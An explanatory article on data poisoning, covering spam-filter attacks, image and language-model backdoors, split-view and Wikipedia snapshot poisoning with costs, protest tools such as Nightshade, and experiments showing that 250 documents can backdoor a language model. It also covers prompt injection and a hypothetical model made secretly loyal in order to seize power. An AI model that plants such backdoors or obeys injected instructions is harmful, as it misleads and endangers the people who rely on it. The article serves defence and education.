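# Data poisoning: how corrupted data compromises AI systems and affects people's lives

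## What data poisoning is and how it changes what an AI system does

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting data that an AI system learns from or relies on, so that the system behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can do this without breaking into the computer that runs the system or changing its code, because anyone who publishes a web page, sends an email or rates a chatbot's answers may already be supplying data to an AI system.

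The idea of data poisoning is older than chatbots. Researchers worked out much of it on spam filters, which are still the easiest place to see it happen because they learn by little more than counting.

### How a model learns, and what false examples do to it

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Nobody tells a learning spam filter that "lottery" is a suspicious word. Users sort their mail into spam and legitimate messages, the filter counts how often each word turns up in each pile, and the counts become scores. If s of S spam messages and h of H legitimate messages contain a word, its score is

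score = (s/S) / (s/S + h/H)

A word scores 1 if it occurs only in spam, 0 if it occurs only in legitimate mail, and 0.5 if it is equally common in both.

An imaginary company trains its spam filter on 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. The word "invoice" appears in 20 of the spam messages (2%) and 180 of the legitimate ones (18%), so its spam score is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18) = 0.10, which is strong evidence that a message is genuine. An attacker then sends 200 junk messages containing "invoice", and the staff correctly mark them as spam. The word now appears in 220 of 1,200 spam messages (18.3%), and its score rises to 0.183 / (0.183 + 0.18), or about 0.50. The filter no longer treats "invoice" as evidence that a message is genuine, and it starts marking real invoices as spam.

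Nobody at the company made a mistake, and every label is correct. The damage comes entirely from what the attacker chose to put in the messages. Later messages raise the score less than earlier ones, which helps the defender. The first 50 raise it from 0.10 to 0.27, but going from 500 to 1,000 raises it only from 0.66 to 0.74. The score also can't pass 0.85 while 18% of the company's legitimate mail contains the word.

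A spam filter rarely classifies a message by one word. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes how SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time, classifies a message. It computes the ratio above for each word and adjusts it for words that have appeared only a few times. Then it takes up to 150 of the message's most indicative words, leaving out any that score between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines their scores into one number. A message that scores up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything between is "unsure". Such a filter would ignore "invoice" at 0.50 and judge a genuine bill by its other words. But the attacker could have put "payment", "due" and "attached" into the same 200 messages, without sending any more.

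Neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots and image classifiers, store what they learn in millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, rather than in a table of words. During training, a program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the next token (a word or a piece of one). No step checks whether the text is true, so a false sentence changes the parameters through the same process as a true one. After training, there is no column of counts where an auditor could look up the 200 odd messages.

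### The four places where data enters

A chatbot can take in data at four points: pretraining, fine-tuning, retrieval and assistant memory.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, usually on text or images from the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of text to make the best use of its computing budget. No staff could read that much, so developers depend on automatic filters and on the good faith of the many strangers who produce the data.

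In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset to fit it to a task or make it follow rules. The data might be sample answers for the model to imitate, or people's judgements about which of two answers is better. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that these narrower datasets are easier to influence. Vassilev and colleagues add that developers may deliberately gather human feedback from a large number of participants.

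Retrieval happens after training and does not change the model's parameters. When a user asks a question, the system looks up web pages or stored documents and gives them to the model along with the question, to use in its answer. Assistant memory is similar, but the assistant saves facts and instructions from one conversation ("the user is allergic to penicillin") and supplies them to the model in later ones.

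For a defender, the most important distinction is between poisoning that changes the model and poisoning that changes what a finished model reads. Training-data poisoning changes the model through corrupted data in pretraining or fine-tuning. It may affect everyone who uses that model or other products built on it, and deleting the bad data from the dataset afterwards does not fix the model already in use. Input poisoning corrupts the web pages, documents or saved memories that a finished model reads when it answers. It affects only the people whose questions bring up the corrupted material, or the one person whose assistant saved it, and it normally ends when someone removes that material.

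The same web page can reach an AI system through both retrieval and training. Hershkovitz points out that a chatbot may retrieve articles from the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of sites, and that a developer may later collect the same articles for a training set.

### What else can go wrong with data

Honest mistakes can produce the same numbers as an attack. If a careless clerk had filed 200 real messages about invoices under spam, "invoice" would have ended up with the same score of about 0.50. So inspecting a model may show that it learned something false without showing that anyone intended it. However, a clerk's mistakes tend to be scattered, while an attacker puts all the errors where they help the attack most and changes tactics once the defender reacts.

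Biased data is a separate problem, since every record in it may be accurate. Suppose nearly all the Portuguese messages a company has received were spam. Its filter will learn to block Portuguese, and a real customer who writes in that language will get no reply. The filter fails because the earlier messages were a poor guide to later ones, even though nobody corrupted the data.

Security researchers use the term "evasion" for an attack that disguises one input without changing the model or its reference material. A spammer who misspells "lottery" to get past a filter, for example, doesn't change how the filter treats the next person's mail. Nelson and colleagues distinguish the attacks they study, which interfere with training, from the older practice of rewording spam until it gets through.

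Prompt injection is the hardest of these to keep separate. It is text within the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. A planted page that falsely describes a clinic as accredited is input poisoning but not prompt injection, because it contains no instruction. A planted page that tells the model to recommend the clinic and ignore other sources is both. A user who types a rule-breaking instruction directly into the chat has not poisoned any data.

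An attacker can also tamper with the model directly, which specialists call model poisoning. Someone who edits the parameters, or takes over the training program and distributes the resulting model, can build in hidden behaviour without corrupting a dataset. The victim may be unable to tell this from training-data poisoning by looking at the outputs, but preventing it takes different precautions, chiefly checking where the model file came from.

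Published work does not keep to these distinctions consistently. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) say in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that "poisoning" is underspecified even among researchers, since some mean only corrupted data while others include a corrupted training procedure. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack on the training stage, but they also call corrupted documents in a retrieval system "knowledge base poisoning" and classify it under prompt injection. In Hershkovitz's memorandum, the chapter on definitions limits data poisoning to training, but the opening summary extends it to "upstream knowledge repositories" and counts the Pravda network as a case.

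News reports and regulators often use the wider meaning too, calling it data poisoning when someone plants web pages for chatbots to find, such as the pages about an invented wristband named the Apollo-9. This usage is reasonable, since the data is corrupt and the answers are wrong. But the model itself has not changed, so retraining it is the wrong remedy, because the pages would still be online.

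### What attackers want, and how researchers measure it

An attacker who corrupts training data usually wants one of three results.

The bluntest kind of poisoning attack makes the model worse at everything, until people stop using it. Security researchers call this an availability attack. For example, a spam filter that throws away a third of the real mail is unusable, and once the victim switches it off, all the spam arrives. Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance monitoring usually catches this kind of attack because the drop in performance is large.

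Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because the attacker wants the model to be wrong about only one case, or a handful, and right about everything else. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants a customer's spam filter to block a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the rival's company name, products and employees. After the filter is next trained, the rival's real message looks like spam to it. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". The target can also be a group, such as one category of customer.

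A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, an image pattern or a circumstance. Gu and colleagues introduced the idea for neural networks in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class they chose. The network learned to connect the patch with that class, and then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. Other researchers later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. With language models the trigger is typically text, and in one laboratory experiment 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues point out that, in the work they survey on predictive models, only backdoor attacks require the attacker both to corrupt the training data and to get the trigger into an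 input later.

Two measures describe how well such an attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary inputs with no trigger. Suppose a team tests a backdoored road-sign classifier (the numbers are invented). It classifies 960 of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 962 for an unpoisoned model. It also reads 490 of 500 photographs of stop signs with a small yellow square in the corner as speed limits. The attack success rate is therefore 98%, while clean accuracy is 96.0%, too close to the unpoisoned model's 96.2% to raise suspicion.

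The team could run the second test only because it knew about the yellow square. A defender usually does not know the trigger, and an attacker who plants a backdoor or a single chosen error wants clean accuracy to stay high, so high clean accuracy is weak evidence that a model is safe. The exception is general degradation, where the attacker aims to lower accuracy.

An attack success rate means little without the rate at which an unpoisoned model makes the same error. If a clean classifier already misread 10% of those stop signs, the backdoor would account only for misreadings above that rate. Accuracy is also hard to define for a model that writes text, because there is often no single right answer. Fendley and colleagues therefore prefer the term "clean performance" and allow several measures of it at once. They also treat attack success as a matter of degree, which can be measured, for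 instance, by testing whether the output contains an insult.

### From spam filters to Tay

By the early 2000s, spammers were padding their messages with innocent words, and the makers of filters disagreed about whether it worked. The programmer John Graham-Cumming tested two attacks on POPFile, a filter that learns from each user's mail, and presented them at a conference at MIT in 2004. According to *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04% of the altered messages delivered. The second attack worked, but it required sending 10,000 messages to a single user. It used hidden images to detect when a message had reached the inbox, and Graham-Cumming trained a second filter on that data to learn which words helped. This produced a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

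People called this "Bayesian poisoning", after the statistics inside the filters, but most of it was disguise. The filter that learned from the feedback belonged to the attacker. A report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, also from 2004, comes closer to poisoning in the strict sense, because they put common English words into the spam that a filter trained on. As Graham-Cumming summarises it, the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. (Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that learns to recognise computer worms. On this evidence the date looks a little late.)

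Graham-Cumming then tried a true training attack, which works through the other half of the formula. Each extra spam message raises S, the total number of spam messages, and so slightly lowers the score of every spam word that the message does not contain. Graham-Cumming sent a filter one-word messages, each a different string of random letters, while the filter retrained itself on every message it received. After 341,700 of these messages, the share of real spam it caught had fallen from 99.80% to about 97%, with 101 of 3,417 spam messages getting through. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning is real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

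Nelson and colleagues cast doubt on that verdict with an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's mail, and that an attacker can write the body of an email but cannot stop it being labelled as spam. Their attack emails contained nearly all the words there are, so the attacker did not need to know which words were typical of a stranger's mail. The difficulty of knowing this was an old argument for the safety of these filters. With a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, 101 attack emails built from the 90,000 most common words in a collection of online newsgroup posts made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

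The attack emails made up 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the text, because each contained a small dictionary's worth of words. The common description of the attack as "1% of the data" is therefore badly wrong if data means text. Nelson and colleagues report that at 2% of the messages, the attack emails held about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original dataset. At 1%, the ratio would be roughly half that. The experiment shows only that a few messages can ruin such a filter when nothing limits how much each one contributes.

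The researchers also tried the rival-bid attack. When the attacker used 100 attack emails against a mailbox of 5,000 and had a 50% chance of guessing each word of the target message, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. This figure is rough because the trials used only 20 target emails. The researchers then tested a defence that refuses to learn from any message that makes the filter perform worse on a sample of known mail. It caught every dictionary email and wrongly rejected no ordinary spam, but it could not pick out the messages aimed at one future email, because they barely affected how the filter classified the sample.

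All of this took place in laboratories. In *interesting paper*, a 2008 post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 report, remarked on how similar the new attack was to the earlier one and said he had not seen spammers using it. Attempts outside the laboratory followed, against systems that kept learning from what strangers sent them. Vassilev and colleagues describe campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and a case in which someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family of programs.

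Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known case of data poisoning but also the most doubtful. It talked like a teenage girl. It sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, and by the end some praised Hitler. Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack. Vassilev and colleagues list Tay as the first real-world example of a poisoning attack, and Hershkovitz includes it among the main cases.

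Whether Tay is a case of data poisoning depends on whether the bot learned from what users told it. CNN (2016) reported that Tay would post anything a user told it to repeat. A function that only repeats the user's words is badly designed, but it hasn't been poisoned, because the bot learns nothing from them. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) argued that dictated phrases did enter Tay's language system, where the bot could reuse and recombine them in later conversations with other people. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives this some support, because it quotes offensive replies that nobody had asked Tay to repeat.

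Those replies could also have come from the public data Microsoft used to build Tay before its release, which may already have contained ugly phrases. PCWorld noted at the time that Microsoft's apology did not explain how the attack worked, and wrote that "many believe" Tay learned the phrases it parroted. Users clearly set out to make Tay offensive. It is plausible but unproven that they changed the model rather than just using it. Settling the question would require Microsoft's own record of what Tay stored and when.

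## Finding out who can alter the data

From the start, an organisation that runs its own AI system can keep the kind of record that would settle a case like Tay's. It can begin with an inventory of every data source that the system learns from or reads. For each source, staff write down who can write to it, whether anyone reviews changes, when the system copies it, and whether they could recover a past version.

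Some people can alter a source indirectly. If a clerk uploads every leaflet that a drug company emails in, the company can add files to the leaflet folder. A review protects the system only if it happens before the system copies the data. After an attack, staff also need to know when the data was copied so they can work out which version of the model, or which week's answers, a bad change could have affected. With a copy of the data from before the change, they can see exactly what was altered and restore the clean data or retrain the model on it.

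Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a guide from a security company, argues that a security team has more control over who can write to the data than over the poison itself. The guide also reports that none of the analyst reports and surveys its writers checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens. Defenders therefore can't rank data sources by past attacks, and the next best option is to rank them by who can alter them.

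### One hospital's inventory

An imaginary hospital runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments, medicines and care after surgery. Its technical staff downloaded a free base model from a public repository, fine-tuned it, and connected it to the hospital's documents.

| Data source | Who can write to it | Who reviews changes | When the system copies it | Past version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
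| Web text behind the base model | Anyone with a web page | The developer's filters; details unknown | Before release; dates unknown | Not available to the hospital |
| Base model file from a public repository | The developer, or anyone who takes over the developer's account | Nobody at the hospital | At each upgrade, about once a year | Yes, technical staff keep old files |
| 4,000 sample answers for fine-tuning | 12 writers at an outside agency | A nurse, who checks 1 in 20 | Twice a year | Yes, dated copies |
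| Patients' ratings of answers | Anyone who opens the chat page | Nobody | Every Sunday, for automatic fine-tuning | No |
| Model updates from five partner hospitals | Technical staff at each partner | Nobody sees the partners' data | Monthly | Only of the combined model |
| National health website | Its editors | Its editors | Whenever a question calls for it | The hospital keeps no copy |
| Leaflets, dosing sheets and opening hours on a shared drive | 340 employees | A pharmacist, for dosing sheets only | Every night | Yes, for 30 days |
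| Facts the assistant saves about a patient | The patient, and possibly the writer of any text the patient pastes in | Nobody | At once | No |

The ratings are the weakest source here. Anyone can submit them, nobody reviews them, the chatbot trains on them every week, and the hospital keeps no earlier copies. Staff could fix most of this in an afternoon by turning off the automatic training and storing the ratings with their dates.

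The shared drive is less safe than it looks, because only the dosing sheets are checked a second time and the backups go back only 30 days. If someone notices in June that a wound care leaflet has been wrong since March, the backups will no longer contain the correct text, and patients may have been reading the wrong advice for three months.

Staff can't fill in the first row because they can't find out who wrote the pages the base model was trained on. They should still write "unknown", since an empty cell looks like one that nobody has checked. They can then ask the supplier about each "unknown".

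### How people reach each source

A web crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds, so anyone who publishes a page it visits adds to the resulting dataset. Common Crawl is one of the largest public collections of crawled pages. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page against and no curator who could spot a malicious edit.

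Anyone can upload or download models on Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing them. Vectra AI reports that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the model repository then at the top of the site's trending list. The incident shows that a model's popularity is not evidence that anyone has inspected it, although it wasn't data poisoning, because malware attacks the computer that opens the file. A model with a backdoor could spread in the same way and would be harder to catch, because a virus scanner looks for harmful code and a backdoor is only a pattern in the model's parameters. Many uploaded models are also modified versions of other uploaded models, so an inventory should list every earlier model each one is based on.

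Hired labellers supply the sample answers and judgements for fine-tuning. Employing many of them reduces each person's influence, but the developer then knows less about each one, especially if an agency subcontracts the work. If nobody records which labeller produced which label, a developer who discovers one dishonest worker may have to throw out the whole batch.

When a developer trains a model on user feedback, anyone who can rate its answers can alter its training data, even though the rating buttons look like a customer survey. One person can also open many accounts. A private clinic that wanted the hospital's patients could mark down every answer that recommended the hospital's own physiotherapists.

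Hospitals that can't pool patient records for privacy reasons sometimes train a model together using federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a coordinator only the resulting changes in the parameters. The coordinator averages the changes and sends everyone the combined model. Because the records stay private, nobody outside a hospital can check them for poisoned data. In a group of six, each hospital has a sixth of the influence only if the coordinator limits how large a change it can send; without a limit, one bad update can outweigh the other five.

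Insiders have write access because their jobs require it. The outside agency's manager, the pharmacist and the administrator of the shared drive could each corrupt part of the hospital's table, and the pharmacist is also the reviewer. The usual remedy is to require a second person to approve changes and to keep a log that the person making them can't edit.

### Two ways into public datasets

Hundreds of papers on poisoning had assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. Carlini and colleagues checked whether an outsider with little money could do so, and in 2022 and 2023 they found two ways to alter public datasets of the time.

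The first attack exploits the way many image datasets are distributed. Because storage is expensive and copyright is a worry, the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The content at an address can change after the maintainer compiles the list. When a website owner lets a domain name lapse, whoever buys it controls what later users of the dataset download from that site. The paper calls this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the user see different things at the same address.

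At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, the share rose to at least 0.05%. New datasets were exposed too. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M's images for under $1,000 on the day it was released, because the dataset had taken nearly a year to collect and some of the earliest sites' domains had already lapsed.

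The researchers then bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged who requested the missing images. They returned an error message instead of poisoned images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned the domains could have corrupted.

Someone who buys a domain can change the pictures it hosts but not their captions in the dataset. To test whether the attack would still work, the team replaced 1,000 images in its own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable worked more than 90% of the time.

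Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owners and images. In the smaller dataset they found one, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found none, though they could inspect only a few thousand of its 5.6 million domains. About three-quarters of those domains had at least one altered image, nearly always for innocent reasons such as resizing, so a changed file alone is weak evidence of poisoning.

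The second weakness concerned Wikipedia, where volunteers undo much of the vandalism within minutes. Dataset makers use snapshots rather than the live site, and the English Wikipedia took these twice a month by working through its articles in a predictable order. An attacker who knew roughly when the snapshot would reach an article could make a false edit just beforehand. The edit would stay in the snapshot permanently, even after editors removed it from the site.

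The team could predict the moment to within about half an hour for most articles. Since about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour, the team estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of English articles. The researchers calculated this figure without editing any articles. It doesn't account for the bans and limits on rapid editing that would stop anyone trying this on such a scale, but those limits would barely hinder an attacker interested in a dozen articles. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, with an estimated 25.3% of articles vulnerable in the worst case. The risk is greatest for smaller languages with little other text, because developers of models for them tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

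After the warning, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published a hash for every image. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers added an option to check these hashes to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. Checking hashes stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards every image that has changed for any other reason. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would discard the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless.

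Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older collections of face photographs had hashes, but nearly all the download scripts that people used ignored them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had none. For Wikipedia, the team suggested shuffling the order in which the snapshot captures articles, or holding the snapshot back for a day to give editors time to correct it. The team estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before publication.

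Neither remedy helps against a dishonest maintainer, who could corrupt a picture first and then publish a perfectly valid hash of it.

### Who has a reason to do it

Access shows who could alter the data. Motive helps a defender guess who might bother, and where.

Sellers want a chatbot to recommend their products. Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję*, a Polish news report, describes research suggesting that companies can easily slip promotional text into sites that AI systems draw on, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Some pay specialists to do it. Criminals plant pages to get fake shops into AI recommendations, according to blue News' *Trump stirbt an Tollwut*. States want chatbots to repeat their version of events, as with the Pravda network. All three need answers to change soon and care little whether the model itself changes, so they have most reason to target the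 material a chatbot looks up.

Insiders may act from a grudge or for a bribe. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers a more ambitious attacker, who poisons an advanced model so that it is secretly loyal to them and helps them seize power. This scenario is hypothetical and comes from a self-described rough research note, but it explains why a leading AI developer has to worry about people whom a hospital can ignore.

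The hospital's own list of possible attackers is more ordinary. It might include a rival clinic, a seller of supplements, a swindler with a fake pharmacy and a former employee whose password still works, and none of them needs to alter the base model.

Protesters are unusual because many openly say they want AI systems to get worse. They have no particular interest in a hospital, but the pages they plant may still end up in its data.

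### Poisoning as protest

Nightshade, a free program for artists from the University of Chicago, is the most carefully studied of these efforts. In *Nightshade*, its makers Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) counted captions in LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned pictures for image generators. Only about 0.1% of the captions mention a dog, and over 92% of the nouns each appear with fewer than 0.04% of the pictures. Someone who wants to spoil a single concept therefore has to counter only the pictures of that concept and closely related ones.

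A crude way to poison an image generator is to label pictures of cats as dogs. In tests, this took 500 to 1,000 pictures, and a filter that compares each picture with its caption caught 89% of them. Nightshade instead slightly alters a real picture of a dog. A person still sees a dog, and the caption is accurate, but the features an image generator extracts from the picture resemble those of a cat.

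In the laboratory, 100 such pictures made Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, draw the wrong thing 85% of the time, and 200 raised this to 96%. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy" and "husky", so rewording the request didn't avoid the problem. When the team poisoned 250 concepts at once, pictures of things nobody had targeted also got worse. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the model's score rose from 15.0 to 39.6, compared with 49.4 for random noise.

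Shan and colleagues also found that the number of altered pictures needed grows in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the same concept and related ones, at about 2% of them. At that ratio, 100 altered pictures would correspond to only 5,000 clean ones. If the ratio held for the whole of LAION-Aesthetic, where some 600,000 captions mention dogs, an attack on that concept would take at least 12,000 altered pictures, which a large movement could manage but a single artist could not. For a rare subject, or the style of a little-known painter, a hundred might well be enough.

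Anyone can download Nightshade, so Foerster and colleagues could easily alter pictures with it to train a countermeasure called *LightShed* (2025). LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, raised no false alarms on clean ones, and removed the alterations. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, said the team wanted to warn artists and encourage better tools. It put the combined downloads of Nightshade and Glaze, a related program that hinders the copying of an artist's style, at almost nine million. The downloads show that many people wanted protection, but not how many altered pictures reached a training set or survived the cleaning if they did.

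Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, has the broader stated aim of damaging machine intelligence, which its website calls a threat to the human species. Futurism reported that the project gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to an endless supply of corrupted text, mostly computer code with mistakes. The claim that its members work at major US AI companies comes from one anonymous source. Futurism left open how many sites would take part and whether developers could filter the material out.

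The third effort is mostly a joke. In January 2026 someone set up a Reddit group for feeding nonsense to AI systems. Reddit's spokesperson and other reports call it r/poisonai, but AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls it r/poison. Membership counts from the same week in August 2026 range from 34,000 to 46,000. The group's anonymous moderator told Exame that the only motive was hatred of generative AI (*Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário*, 2026).

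The group's favourite story was that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after the vice president, JD Vance, bit him. In the comments, members played along and complained whenever an AI system called the story false. According to blue News, an automated site posing as a local television station in West Virginia then turned the posts into a news article. By late June, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary, Search Assist, was reporting that Trump was dead. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the fake station's article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and corrected the answer. Another company's AI search, Brave's, also repeated the story.

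This incident was input poisoning, so correcting the search results was enough. The same posts could still enter training data, since Google pays Reddit $60 million a year to train on its conversations. Reddit has taken no action against the group because it regards the content as obvious satire. A human reader would agree, but the joke had lost its context by the time it reached DuckDuckGo as a news article.

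### Self-defence and bystanders

Artists who alter their pictures to disrupt AI training argue that asking developers not to use their work has failed. A website can carry a notice telling crawlers to stay away, and an artist can join an opt-out list. But Shan and colleagues observe that compliance is voluntary, that small AI companies have no incentive to comply, and that nobody can reliably detect a violation. Altering the pictures penalizes only developers who ignore these requests, since those who respect them never train on the pictures. The Nightshade team's stated goal, which MediaNama (2024) quotes, is "not to break models, but to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data".

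Poisoning a model can harm its users as well as its developer. Shan and colleagues write that Nightshade alters a model's behaviour for all its users. Those users could include a child who asks for a picture of a puppy and has taken nothing from any artist. A bad picture of a puppy is a small harm, and an artist could reasonably consider it justified. Faulty code can do more harm, because a programmer may build it into something that other people depend on. The self-defence argument is therefore much stronger for Nightshade than for Poison Fountain, which also doesn't protect any particular work from being copied.

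Three academics at Monash University, writing in Stuff (2026), compare data poisoning with the sabotage that workers have used in labour disputes, and argue that it may count as civil disobedience where the law permits serious injustice. They cite the philosopher John Rawls in support, but Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public act that appeals to the community's sense of justice, and poisoning works best when it is hidden. The academics concede that, because people trust AI systems too much, poisoning may add to the harms it protests against. They also think it may break computer-misuse laws in the US and UK. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, a Spanish newspaper article, raises but does not answer the question of whether an artist would be liable if a poisoned model hurt someone else.

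Others doubt that poisoning data achieves much as resistance. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems, citing an invented cat in a top hat that Google's AI summaries described as speaking Cantonese. But Wilkowski finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. Manipulating the summaries shows that they are unreliable, but it doesn't get artists paid.

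The strongest evidence that protesters can affect commercial products comes from search summaries, where DuckDuckGo and Brave both repeated a planted story. Even there the results are mixed. When Exame searched Google for "Dr. Poi Sonai", a character whose name is a pun on "poison AI", the AI answer gave an elaborate account of the character's origins but correctly called it a joke. The evidence for trained models is more limited because Nightshade was tested in a laboratory, on research models and openly available ones. Those results don't establish what would happen at a company that filters its data and can run a tool like LightShed first.

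TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large commercial models are hard to poison for this reason, and that hospitals and banks are in greater danger because their systems often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. That is plausible if the attacker targets a particular hospital. A protester's posts on Reddit, by contrast, could reach the imaginary hospital's patients only through the base model or through a chatbot that searches the open web. The hospital can block the second route by restricting its chatbot to the national health website and the hospital's own documents.

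## How much poisoned data it takes

An inventory shows who can alter a system's data, but not how much they would have to alter. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of a model's training text, a small model that learns from 12 billion tokens would require 12 million poisoned tokens, or about 7,000 long web pages. A model that learns from 260 billion tokens would require about 155,000 pages, and a still larger model would be safer simply because of its size.

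If an attacker needs a fixed number of pages rather than a fixed share of the training data, a larger dataset gives no protection. It may even help the attacker, because the developer collects from more places where the pages could be planted.

### The earlier estimate

Researchers who poisoned the pretraining data of language models used to report the amount of poison as a share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1% corrupted text. They then fine-tuned the models into chatbots in the usual way to see how much of the poison's effect remained.

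The researchers tried four attacks. Three used a trigger that made the model either produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or obey harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model prefer one product to another or get a fact wrong. All but the harmful-request attack still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. The gibberish attack, the simplest, worked even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned, or one token in 100,000.

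However, every model in the experiment, regardless of size, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, each trained on the same million poisoned tokens, so the results could not show whether the attack depended on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the training data.

### The 72-model experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They kept the number fixed while giving larger models more clean data. The team, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and three other institutions, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier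 research had found makes the best use of a computing budget. The team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount.

That makes eight combinations of model and dataset. For each one, the team tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data, and trained each version three times with different random seeds, for a total of 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

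Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

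perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. It counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse by that point.

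The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens of training data. The last column of this table gives the number of documents of the same length that an attacker would need if the attack took 0.1% of the data.

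| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in 0.1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

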